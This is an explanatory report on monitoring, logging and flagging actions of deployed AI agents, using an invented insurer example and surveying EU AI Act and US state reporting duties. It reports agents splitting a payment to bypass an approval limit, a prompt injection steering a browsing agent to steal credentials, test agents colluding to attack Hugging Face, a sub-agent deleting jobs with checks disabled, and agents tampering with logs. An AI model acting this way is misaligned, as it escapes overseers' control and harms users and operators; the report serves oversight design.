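# Monitoring and flagging the actions of deployed AI agents

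## What is being monitored, and by whom

Monitoring deployed AI agents means recording what they do in use, picking out the actions that need attention and examining them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. An agent can send a letter that a chatbot would only draft, and may also transfer the money the letter mentions. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), similarly describes agents as systems that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions, and does not count a system as an agent just because it can look things up.

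The share of "action" tools, with which agents edit files, run code or carry out transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). The organisations that run agents need to catch errors and fraud, and the authorities need to know when agents do serious harm, so both have an interest in deciding which actions deserve attention. A bad choice can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, or produce a scheme that passes inspection but catches nothing. Much of the dispute over monitoring is about who should make this choice.

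### One claims payment

The example here is an insurer that has handed its routine claims to AI agents. The insurer and all its figures are invented, but the DRCF paper notes that Allianz has launched a real system in which seven specialised agents work together on a single claim for spoiled food.

A policyholder's freezer fails in a power cut, and she claims 340 euros for its contents. Settling her claim is one task, meaning a single job given to an agent, with all the actions taken to complete it. The agent opens her policy record, looks up the power cut, reads her receipts, updates the claim file, instructs the bank to pay and writes to her. Each step that affects or queries something outside the agent is an action. Adding up the receipts inside the model does neither, so it is not an action. An action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request from the model to another piece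 of software. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the tool call as the point where a model's output becomes action.

The log is the stored record of these actions and their circumstances, such as the time and the amount. Suppose it shows that someone changed the policyholder's bank details two days before the payment, and the insurer has a rule that flags such payments. A flag means that an action or a task has met a criterion for attention. It is not a finding of wrongdoing, and most people with new bank details have simply changed banks. A claims handler then reviews the payment by ringing the policyholder on her old number and recording a decision to pay or refuse. If a thief turns out to have changed the details and taken the money, the insurer may have to make a report, which is a notice about an event to an authority or someone affected.

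The insurer's agents complete 100,000 tasks a week, with about ten actions each, so the log grows by roughly a million actions a week. Twenty of those tasks, or one in 5,000, contain an action that someone should stop or correct. (A real insurer could only estimate that number.) An employee who opened 500 tasks a week at random would expect to find a bad one about once in ten weeks. Random review like this is not a useful check, so operators need criteria for flagging.

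### Why tests and transcripts fall short

The developer, the company that builds the model or agent, tests it before release, but the insurer should not rely on the results because customers change the system afterwards, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains. They train it further, connect it to new tools, or structure the calls to it so that it pursues longer goals. Even two copies of the same model may have different tools and instructions. The software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools is called its harness, and it determines which actions the agent can take, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The insurer's payment limits are part of the harness, and the developer's tests did not cover them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a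 model may perform well on a benchmark while its harness grants credentials too broadly.

Agents also encounter malicious instructions from strangers in the material they read. Srikumar and Nguyen recount a 2025 case in which instructions hidden in a webpage directed Comet, a browsing agent made by Perplexity, to a user's banking site to extract the user's credentials. An insurer's agents could encounter similar instructions, since they read documents from strangers all day.

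Deployed agents also interact with each other. During OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly separate agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Homeland Security Newswire concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they accomplish together. OpenAI describes these as research systems with reduced safeguards, so the case reveals little about how often an ordinary business agent would misbehave, though it is much better evidence of a gap in single-agent testing.

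Reading an agent's text afterwards has a different weakness, because the text may leave out details of what the agent did. On the freezer claim, the closing message might be "claim approved and paid" whichever account received the money. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a research survey, observes that logs hold intermediate decisions and tool interactions that are often missing from final outputs. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that the system that acted may write the explanation that justifies the action. The bank's own confirmation of the payee is better evidence because it comes from outside the agent.

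A reviewer who checks actions one by one can miss a problem even when the list of actions is complete. Suppose an insurer requires human approval for any payment above 5,000 euros. An agent that has to pay out 9,000 euros is blocked by the limit, so it sends three payments of 3,000. Each payment is within the agent's permissions, but together they bypass the approval requirement. The agent may not have intended to evade the rule, since splitting the sum is an obvious way to complete the task.

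Some problems are visible only across many agents. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that rapidly moves data or money between entities, which may be harmless alone but could crash a server or a market if vast numbers of agents did it at once. They suggest flagging collective indicators, such as correlated price movements where agents might be colluding. For the insurer, the equivalent would be forty unrelated claims paid into one account, which no single task would reveal.

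### What each party can see

The operator, here the insurer, runs the agent and is responsible for its use. It can see the most, because the agent's inputs and outputs are visible to it by default. Chan and colleagues use the term "deployer", which also covers a company such as OpenAI when it hosts a model for others, and they note that a deployer may choose not to collect the information available to it. An operator also cannot monitor an agent it does not know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for unsanctioned agents on employees' machines, but it leaves agents that run entirely in the cloud to other controls. Logs can also lack information an investigator would want. In a company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), two developers set up logging in about 32 person-hours, but the system tracks usage by customer organisation, so it does not identify the individual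 who was overseeing the AI.

The developer knows how it built and tested the model. If it also hosts the model, every call passes through its servers, though business customers can often buy terms under which the host keeps logs only briefly (72 hours in a Google arrangement that Chan and colleagues cite) or not at all. A developer that hosts the model could see the instruction to pay 340 euros but not whether the freezer had really failed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 publicly available agent tools, rates the coverage of usage data from model and agent providers as broad but says that providers probably do not monitor the highest-stakes uses.

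The user, who gives the agent its instructions, sees the request and the answer but few of the steps in between. In the example, the user is the claims handler who assigns the work. The reason for using an agent is to spare the handler those steps. Shi and DiFranzo call the result the "reduced-supervision paradox": an agent becomes more valuable as people inspect it less, while accountability comes to depend on whatever has replaced their inspection.

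The owner of the system acted on, in this case the bank, sees only the requests that reach its own service. It does not know about the claim, and it cannot tell whether an agent or a clerk sent a request unless the request carries some identifier. But the bank may know that the same account received money from six other insurers last week, which would not appear in the insurer's log. Srikumar and Nguyen make the general complaint that the data needed for monitoring is spread across actors who do not share it.

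Regulators see less of what deployed agents do than their powers might suggest. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, relies largely on reporting before a system reaches the market, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a report can be accurate when filed and still miss an agent's most consequential effects. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, uses data sets of a billion rows a day to tackle abuse in wholesale markets, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI*. Such data can expose a suspicious trade without showing what an agent inside the firm did to arrive at it. Regulators can also survey the firms they supervise, which may uncover private information, but *How are AI agents used?* finds that such surveys pick up new uses months or a year late.

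The person affected by an agent's action is the worst placed to monitor it. A policyholder whose claim the agent refused, or a neighbour whose name it entered in the wrong file, may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo observe that without notice and an identifier for the action, such a person cannot find the process for challenging it.

Opening the log to everyone would expose the medical and financial details in claims files. Chan and colleagues warn that where agents stand in for people, information about the agents may amount to information about the people, which companies or governments could use for surveillance. They would give each party only the detail and records that its legitimate purpose requires. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for separate audiences, all tied to the same action identifier. An auditor would see permissions and policy versions, while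 the affected person would see the action that concerned her, the organisation responsible and a way to seek correction.

### From record to report

Monitoring has five steps. The operator records the agent's actions in a log, flags those that meet certain criteria, reviews the flagged actions, acts on the problems it confirms, and reports them to whoever needs to know. If an agent wrongly changes bank details, for example, acting can mean stopping a payment or recovering the money, and also removing the permission that let the agent make the change. Each step depends on the one before. If the log omits the change, the criteria can't flag it, and if nobody reviews the flag, the operator won't confirm the problem or act on it.

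*Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's plain-language summary of the 2024 paper, cautions that information does not reduce risk unless someone has an effective process for using it. Discussing the Hugging Face attack, *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Singh calls an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues an assignment "delegated discretion". An insurer that grants an agent this discretion still has to answer for the resulting payment. The DRCF paper likewise holds that organisations that delegate to agents remain responsible for complying with British law.

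Monitors can check an agent's action before or after it happens. A check beforehand can block the action, for example by holding a payment until a rule or a person clears it. Because the decision must be immediate, Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on tools, caps on usage and bans on leaking sensitive information. Real-time monitoring doesn't require a log, just as a messaging service can delete abusive messages without storing the conversation. A check afterwards allows slower judgement and can find harm that nobody would have recognised at the time, but by then the payment may already have gone through. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

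People who approve actions all day stop reading them, so asking a person to approve every step doesn't work. Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate human attention just before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, where the outcome is uncertain, or where the action affects someone other than the person who delegated it. Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, similarly says the need for real-time detection depends on an action's stakes, whether it can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do. By either test, the insurer should hold a doubtful payment before it goes out, but can review the wording of routine letters later.

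Some critics would rather constrain agents from the outset, by confining them to a sealed environment or limiting their capabilities. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that constraints matter, but reply that they assume one can predict the failures. The split payment supports their point, because the insurer had set a limit but had not anticipated that a payment could be split into three.

Laws and regulators set external criteria for flagging, such as a duty to report serious incidents. Operators write internal criteria for their own agents, such as the insurer's rule about recently changed bank details. A regulator is unlikely to think of that rule, and an insurer left to itself might prefer not to look for certain problems. There is therefore a case for a two-tier scheme in which external criteria set a common minimum and internal criteria add to it.

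### The 2024 proposal and its uptake

Much of this thinking goes back to "Visibility into AI Agents", a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues. The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and compares the need for it to employers' need to supervise staff and shareholders' need for audits. It examines three measures. Agent identifiers tell others that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. For example, a payment request could carry a header linked to a card that lists the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they occur, and activity logs preserve inputs and outputs for later investigation. All three had precedents in watermarks, abuse filters and software logs, and the paper presents them as options for study without calling for immediate adoption. People who run agents on their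 own hardware bypass the deployer. In that case, much would depend on the companies that rent out computing power and on service owners, such as a bank that refuses requests from unidentified agents.

Logging is the most clearly established monitoring practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a log of the full chain of execution as a foundational control, along with persistent identifiers for individual agents, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logging. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that requires audit logs to record each action's approver, time, parameters and outcome. The paper also notes that the EU AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, so an operator with an excellent log may still have nobody overseeing the agent.

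Public documents show the same uneven progress. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, and a way for people to contest an action in 1. One person did most of the coding, and the sample was not representative. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, so the counts measure what outsiders can find, which may differ from what operators do.

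A study of the four most widely used agent frameworks found no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which humans had approved which tasks, according to *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), Le Fil IA's machine-written French summary of an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a protocol for records of agent behaviour but defers every technical choice until there is agreement on the requirements. Srikumar and Nguyen say that regulators and developers now agree that real-time monitoring is needed, but that mature infrastructure for it does not yet exist at the scale of deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

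## Recording what agents did

A reviewer who was not watching an agent should be able to tell from the log what it did, who authorized it and what resulted. The reviewer may read the log months later, after the agent has moved to a newer model, the handler who assigned the work has left and the policy record has changed. So the log has to record the circumstances of each action as well as the action itself.

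### What one record contains

Suppose the agent is paying the 340-euro freezer claim, and the insurer's rule about recently changed bank details flags the payment. A claims handler phones the policyholder, who really has changed banks, and releases the money. A complete record of the payment might look like this (all entries are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and task | Action 5 of task F-20817 |
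| Time | Requested 6 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC; sent 14:11:30 |
| Agent and model version | Claims agent, release 3.2; model version of August 2026 |
| Delegated by | Claims handler 117 |
| Instruction | "Settle claim F-20817"; standing instructions, version 14 |
| Permission used | Pay household claims up to 5,000 euros |
| Tool and arguments | Bank payment tool: 340.00 euros, account ending 4471, reference F-20817-5 |
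| Checks | Payment limit: passed. Recent change of bank details: flagged, payment held |
| Approval | Claims handler 204, 14:10, after ringing the policyholder |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment and returned its own reference number |
| Earlier step | Action 4, claim file updated; no sub-agent involved |
| Hash of previous record | 9c1f…07e2 |
| Hash of this record | 47be…d310 |

If release 3.2 misreads receipts, the insurer can use the version number to find every claim that release handled. The task number connects the three payments of 3,000 euros in the split-payment case. The payee's account needs its own field, because a search for forty claims paid into one account will fail if the account number appears only within a page of text. The permission used also needs recording, because it may differ from what the task needed. If an agent makes a routine payment with a supervisor's credentials,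 its set-up is faulty even if the payment was correct.

The log also needs to store what the agent read. At action 1, the agent opened the policy record and received an account number. If the log holds only "policy record opened", a reviewer who looks up the policy next spring will see the account number on file at that time. She can't tell whether the agent paid the wrong account or paid the right one before somebody changed it.

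Engineers call the linked record of a whole task a trace, and each unit of work within it a span. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, whose links run in one direction and never loop back. When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans link to the span that started it. A reviewer who finds a bad payment can then follow the links back to the original instruction.

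Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an incident in which no such links existed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

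Naik and colleagues also want a trace to include the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. That text can help explain a strange choice, but the tool's arguments and result are firmer evidence, because the chain of thought is the agent's own account and the operator may not receive the original. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic summarises its models' thinking by default. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also has a smaller model paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) written between tool calls. This is meant to stop rivals from training their own models on the output, but an operator's log would presumably contain the paraphrase instead of the original.

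### Protecting the log from changes

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log. It might do so because of a malicious instruction, or delete the log just to free up space. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, should therefore write the log using credentials the agent does not have, to storage where entries can be added but not edited. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The staff who run the agent should not administer its log either, since they may want to hide their own mistakes.

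The harness should write one entry before it sends a request and another when the answer arrives. If the agent crashes in between, the reviewer will at least find a request without an answer. (The table above combines the two entries.)

Changes can still happen, and a hash chain makes them visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and altering one digit of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. SHA-256, the function that Naik and colleagues use, gives a fingerprint of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two records that share one. The log calculates each new hash from the new record joined to the previous hash:

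hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

If a thief changes the account number in record 5,000 to conceal where the money went, the altered record no longer produces the hash stored with it. If the thief replaces that hash too, the new hash won't match the one included in record 5,001, so the thief must also replace every later hash in the log.

Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every hash after it, leaving an unbroken chain. Cutting off the last hundred records also leaves a valid chain. The insurer can detect both changes by sending the latest hash and the number of records to an outsider, such as its auditor, every hour. A rewritten or shortened log will not match the hash and record count that the auditor holds.

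Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends signing each action as well, using a key the agent can't access, so that nobody can forge a record without the key. The article, written by someone building a tool for this, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected. That overstates the case, because a log that only a separate team can edit is still evidence, though a determined opponent could challenge it. Naik and colleagues, also describing their own product, claim that such registers provide "immutable ground truth", but a hash can show only that a record has not changed since the log stored it. If the harness recorded the wrong account or missed the payment, the chain will still be intact.

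The receiving system's record can expose those errors. Each night the insurer can compare the bank's list of payments with its own log, matching entries by the reference the payment tool attached. A payment that appears only on the bank's list went out by a route the log does not cover. If a payment appears only in the log, either it failed or the tool wrongly reported success. The agent cannot alter the bank's list, but the comparison works only for actions that someone else's system records. When an agent opens a medical report inside the company, the nearest equivalent is the file server's access log, preferably one run by another team.

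### What storage costs

The insurer's agents take about a million actions a week. A record like the one above, with short tool results, might take up 5 kilobytes, so the records would total 5 gigabytes a week, or 130 gigabytes over 26 weeks. A record with full context includes all the input the model had when it acted, such as the instructions, receipts and earlier conversation. At 200 kilobytes each, those records would total 200 gigabytes a week, or 5.2 terabytes over 26 weeks.

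At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the larger log costs about 104 euros a month and the smaller one less than 3. Backup copies and fast searching would multiply these figures, but the total would still be small for a company that settles 100,000 claims a week, so cost is a poor reason to keep a less detailed log. Ten actions in one task repeat most of the same context, so the insurer can also reduce the cost by storing that context once and having each record point to it.

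### What the log exposes

Privacy is a better reason to limit what is logged. A full-context log brings together medical letters, bank details and correspondence that the insurer had previously kept in separate systems under separate access rules, so a thief who copied the log would get all of them at once. In Europe, data-protection law also requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it.

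MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that participants at a workshop of more than 400 people told NIST, the US standards agency, about a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST may update its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, as a result, but has set no deadline.

A developer that hosts the model may want a copy too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, which would affect customers who now have an agreement that it keeps nothing. Anthropic argues that some attacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It had to look across many requests to catch several attacks that used a customer's stolen account or key. This is a good argument for keeping records somewhere, but it would put a month of the insurer's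 policyholders' details on another company's servers, and ai.rud.is expects some heavily regulated customers to leave.

The insurer can limit the exposure by redacting details before they enter the log. If it removes account numbers, it can no longer find forty claims paid into one account. It can instead use a secret key to turn each number into a code, so that the same account always produces the same code. A hash without a key would be unsafe, because someone could hash every plausible account number and look for matches. Letters and emails are harder to redact, because software that strips out names and diagnoses will miss some and may delete wording that a reviewer needs.

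Erasing a policyholder's details from a record in the hash chain looks the same as tampering. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the sensitive content in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. It should add a random number to the content before hashing, so that nobody can guess short entries by trial. It can later delete both the content and the random number, and the chain will remain valid.

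Restricting access to records preserves evidence that redaction would destroy. A handler who reviews payments might see only the last four digits of an account number. An investigator who needs a medical letter would have to give a reason, and the system would record that she had opened it. But the sensitive material still exists, so a mistake in the access rules can expose it.

The insurer can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. It might keep the short records for 26 weeks, the full context for four weeks, and the full context of flagged tasks until someone closes the case. The short records and four weeks of context take up 930 gigabytes, compared with 5.2 terabytes for keeping everything, and every thousand flagged tasks add about 2 gigabytes. But if a policyholder challenges a refusal in week ten and nobody flagged the task, the insurer will have only the short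 records for it.

Developers sometimes discover problems late. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

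The Act mostly lets the provider choose which fields to log. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 12 requires the logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention hashing or tampering, as Help Net Security acknowledges. Article 13 requires the provider to explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

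Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. An insurer that uses a hosted model would have to keep its harness's log but not the host's record of the same calls. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial-services law already requires.

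The six-month minimum in Article 26(6) limits tiered retention. If a high-risk system automatically logs its full context, a deployer that deletes the context after four weeks will struggle to justify doing so. It would have to argue that the context was never part of the log the Act covers, or that data-protection law required the deletion.

Help Net Security warns developers that their agents are probably high-risk and cites insurance pricing as one case. The Act's list is narrower. It covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so it includes an agent that sets health premiums but probably not one that pays claims for spoiled food. The insurer in the example would log its household claims mainly for its own protection.

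The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026, the deadline that Help Net Security gives, but the EU has since postponed them. The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the deadline, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, recruitment, and life and health insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches the logging requirements risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

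### Standards for logs

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 omits. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight, and an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the logging of AI systems. Neither was complete in April 2026, though the international standard had reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote. The European standard matters more for compliance with the Act, because once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, providers have to judge for themselves which events are relevant to the three purposes.

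Naik and colleagues observe that different agent frameworks produce completely different logs, which makes evidence hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to trace their software, addresses the narrower problem of inconsistent naming. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for invoking an agent and running a tool, with standard names for the agent, the model and the tool. In 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, so the names could change. Names also vary in practice. The examples that Naik and colleagues give start with "llm", whereas OpenTelemetry's names start with "gen_ai", so a search for one will miss the other.

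The 2025 conventions also left out instructions, messages and tool arguments unless the operator chose to include them. This is a sensible default for privacy, but an insurer that kept the default settings would get a log showing that the agent had called the payment tool, but not the amount or the account. The insurer would also need to add its own fields for the permission used and the person who approved the payment.

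### The gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms

From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting stopped Anthropic from recording the traffic that most needed review. Outside vendors recruit and vet contractors who converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Anthropic normally runs classifiers, programs that score each exchange and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. On the contractors' platforms, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of the classifiers' flags, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

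Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The *Risk Report* acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor.

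The same fault could easily occur in an agent's harness, although this case mostly involved contractors holding conversations, not agents acting through tools. The insurer might have a test setting that lets payments skip the hold for changed bank details. If that setting also stopped the harness from recording the results of its checks, the "Checks" field would be blank for exactly the payments that skipped the hold.

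Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could run the check again. One of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examined everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Staff did not read the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had passed, so this result is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 is good at catching misuse.

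The review also depended on how long Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If it had kept them for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, roughly the first five months of transcripts would have been gone by April 2026. Nearly all of the transcripts would have been gone if it had kept them for only 30 days.

Anthropic concluded that other, similar unknown faults were now more likely. thezvi agrees that this should be the main worry, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because that assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. Anthropic says it aims to gather logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them, but central storage would not have recovered flags that nobody had recorded.

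A safer design has separate settings for blocking and recording, and logs every change to either. It also records "check not run" when a check is off, because a blank field looks the same as a check that found nothing. On Anthropic's platforms, such entries would have started appearing in May 2025, and simply counting them could have exposed the fault within days.

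## What the law requires to be flagged

Even with a complete log, the insurer must decide which of its million weekly actions deserve attention, and the law gives little guidance. The statutes below require companies to report certain events, defined mostly by the harm that results. None of them lists actions that an operator must flag, such as payments to a new account, so the operator has to work out from those definitions which actions could cause a reportable event.

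### Monitoring, record-keeping and reporting

The EU AI Act imposes three kinds of duty. A duty to monitor applies all the time. A duty to keep records, such as the one in the Act's logging articles, requires a company to store evidence but not to read it. A duty to report begins only when an event meets a legal definition. A company can fulfil one duty and breach another, for example by logging an incident in full but never reporting it.

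Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. A guide to this duty from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, describes tools that turn the data into indicators and send automatic alerts, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. Such indicators suit problems that affect many tasks. A sudden rise in refused claims might set off an alert, but a single payment to the wrong person probably would not.

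Deployers have a narrower duty. Article 26(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. What they must monitor therefore depends largely on what those instructions cover. A financial institution meets this duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial-services law, so the Act adds little to what an insurer must already do.

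Article 26(5) also requires deployers to notify others in two situations. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Unlike most of the duties discussed here, the duty to warn of a risk can arise before anyone is harmed.

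An insurer that develops its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, by the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. If its system were high-risk, the insurer would have both sets of duties.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives them as follows:

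- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. The draft covers a broad range of system failures, including misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, as Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports. It defines the resulting harm more narrowly, counting an infringement of fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). If an agent refused one policyholder's claim on discriminatory grounds, that person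 might therefore have a good legal complaint even though no reportable serious incident had occurred.

The Commission was supposed to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025 but does not appear to have finalised it. The draft leaves out incidents involving "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind services such as ChatGPT. Article 55 has a separate duty for these incidents.

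### Who must report, to whom and by when

The three American laws in the table are state laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of its intended limits.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | None; monitoring is continuous | None | None | 2 August 2026 |
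| Article 26(5), risks | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor; market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26(5), incidents | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Immediately | Provider first, then importer or distributor and authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
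| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
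| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable public authority | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer of a frontier model | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Beginning of 2027 |

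The reporting periods in Article 73 run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, without waiting for the period to end. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

For uses on the Act's high-risk list, Article 73 requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only infringements of fundamental rights. This could matter to insurers, because DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, already requires them to report major computer incidents.

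The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models gives reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

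Article 73 has formally required providers to report serious incidents in high-risk systems since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, as the amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. However, Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in a postponed section and takes effect only with the other high-risk duties, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms. Until then, a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't apply to any. Even afterwards, the high-risk rules will mostly not cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

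The state laws cover only the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so they place no duty on an insurer that merely uses one. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is catastrophic harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The second is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, if the theft leads to physical harm. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Gomez and colleagues point out that only the fourth applies without confirmed harm.

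### The American practices of October 2026

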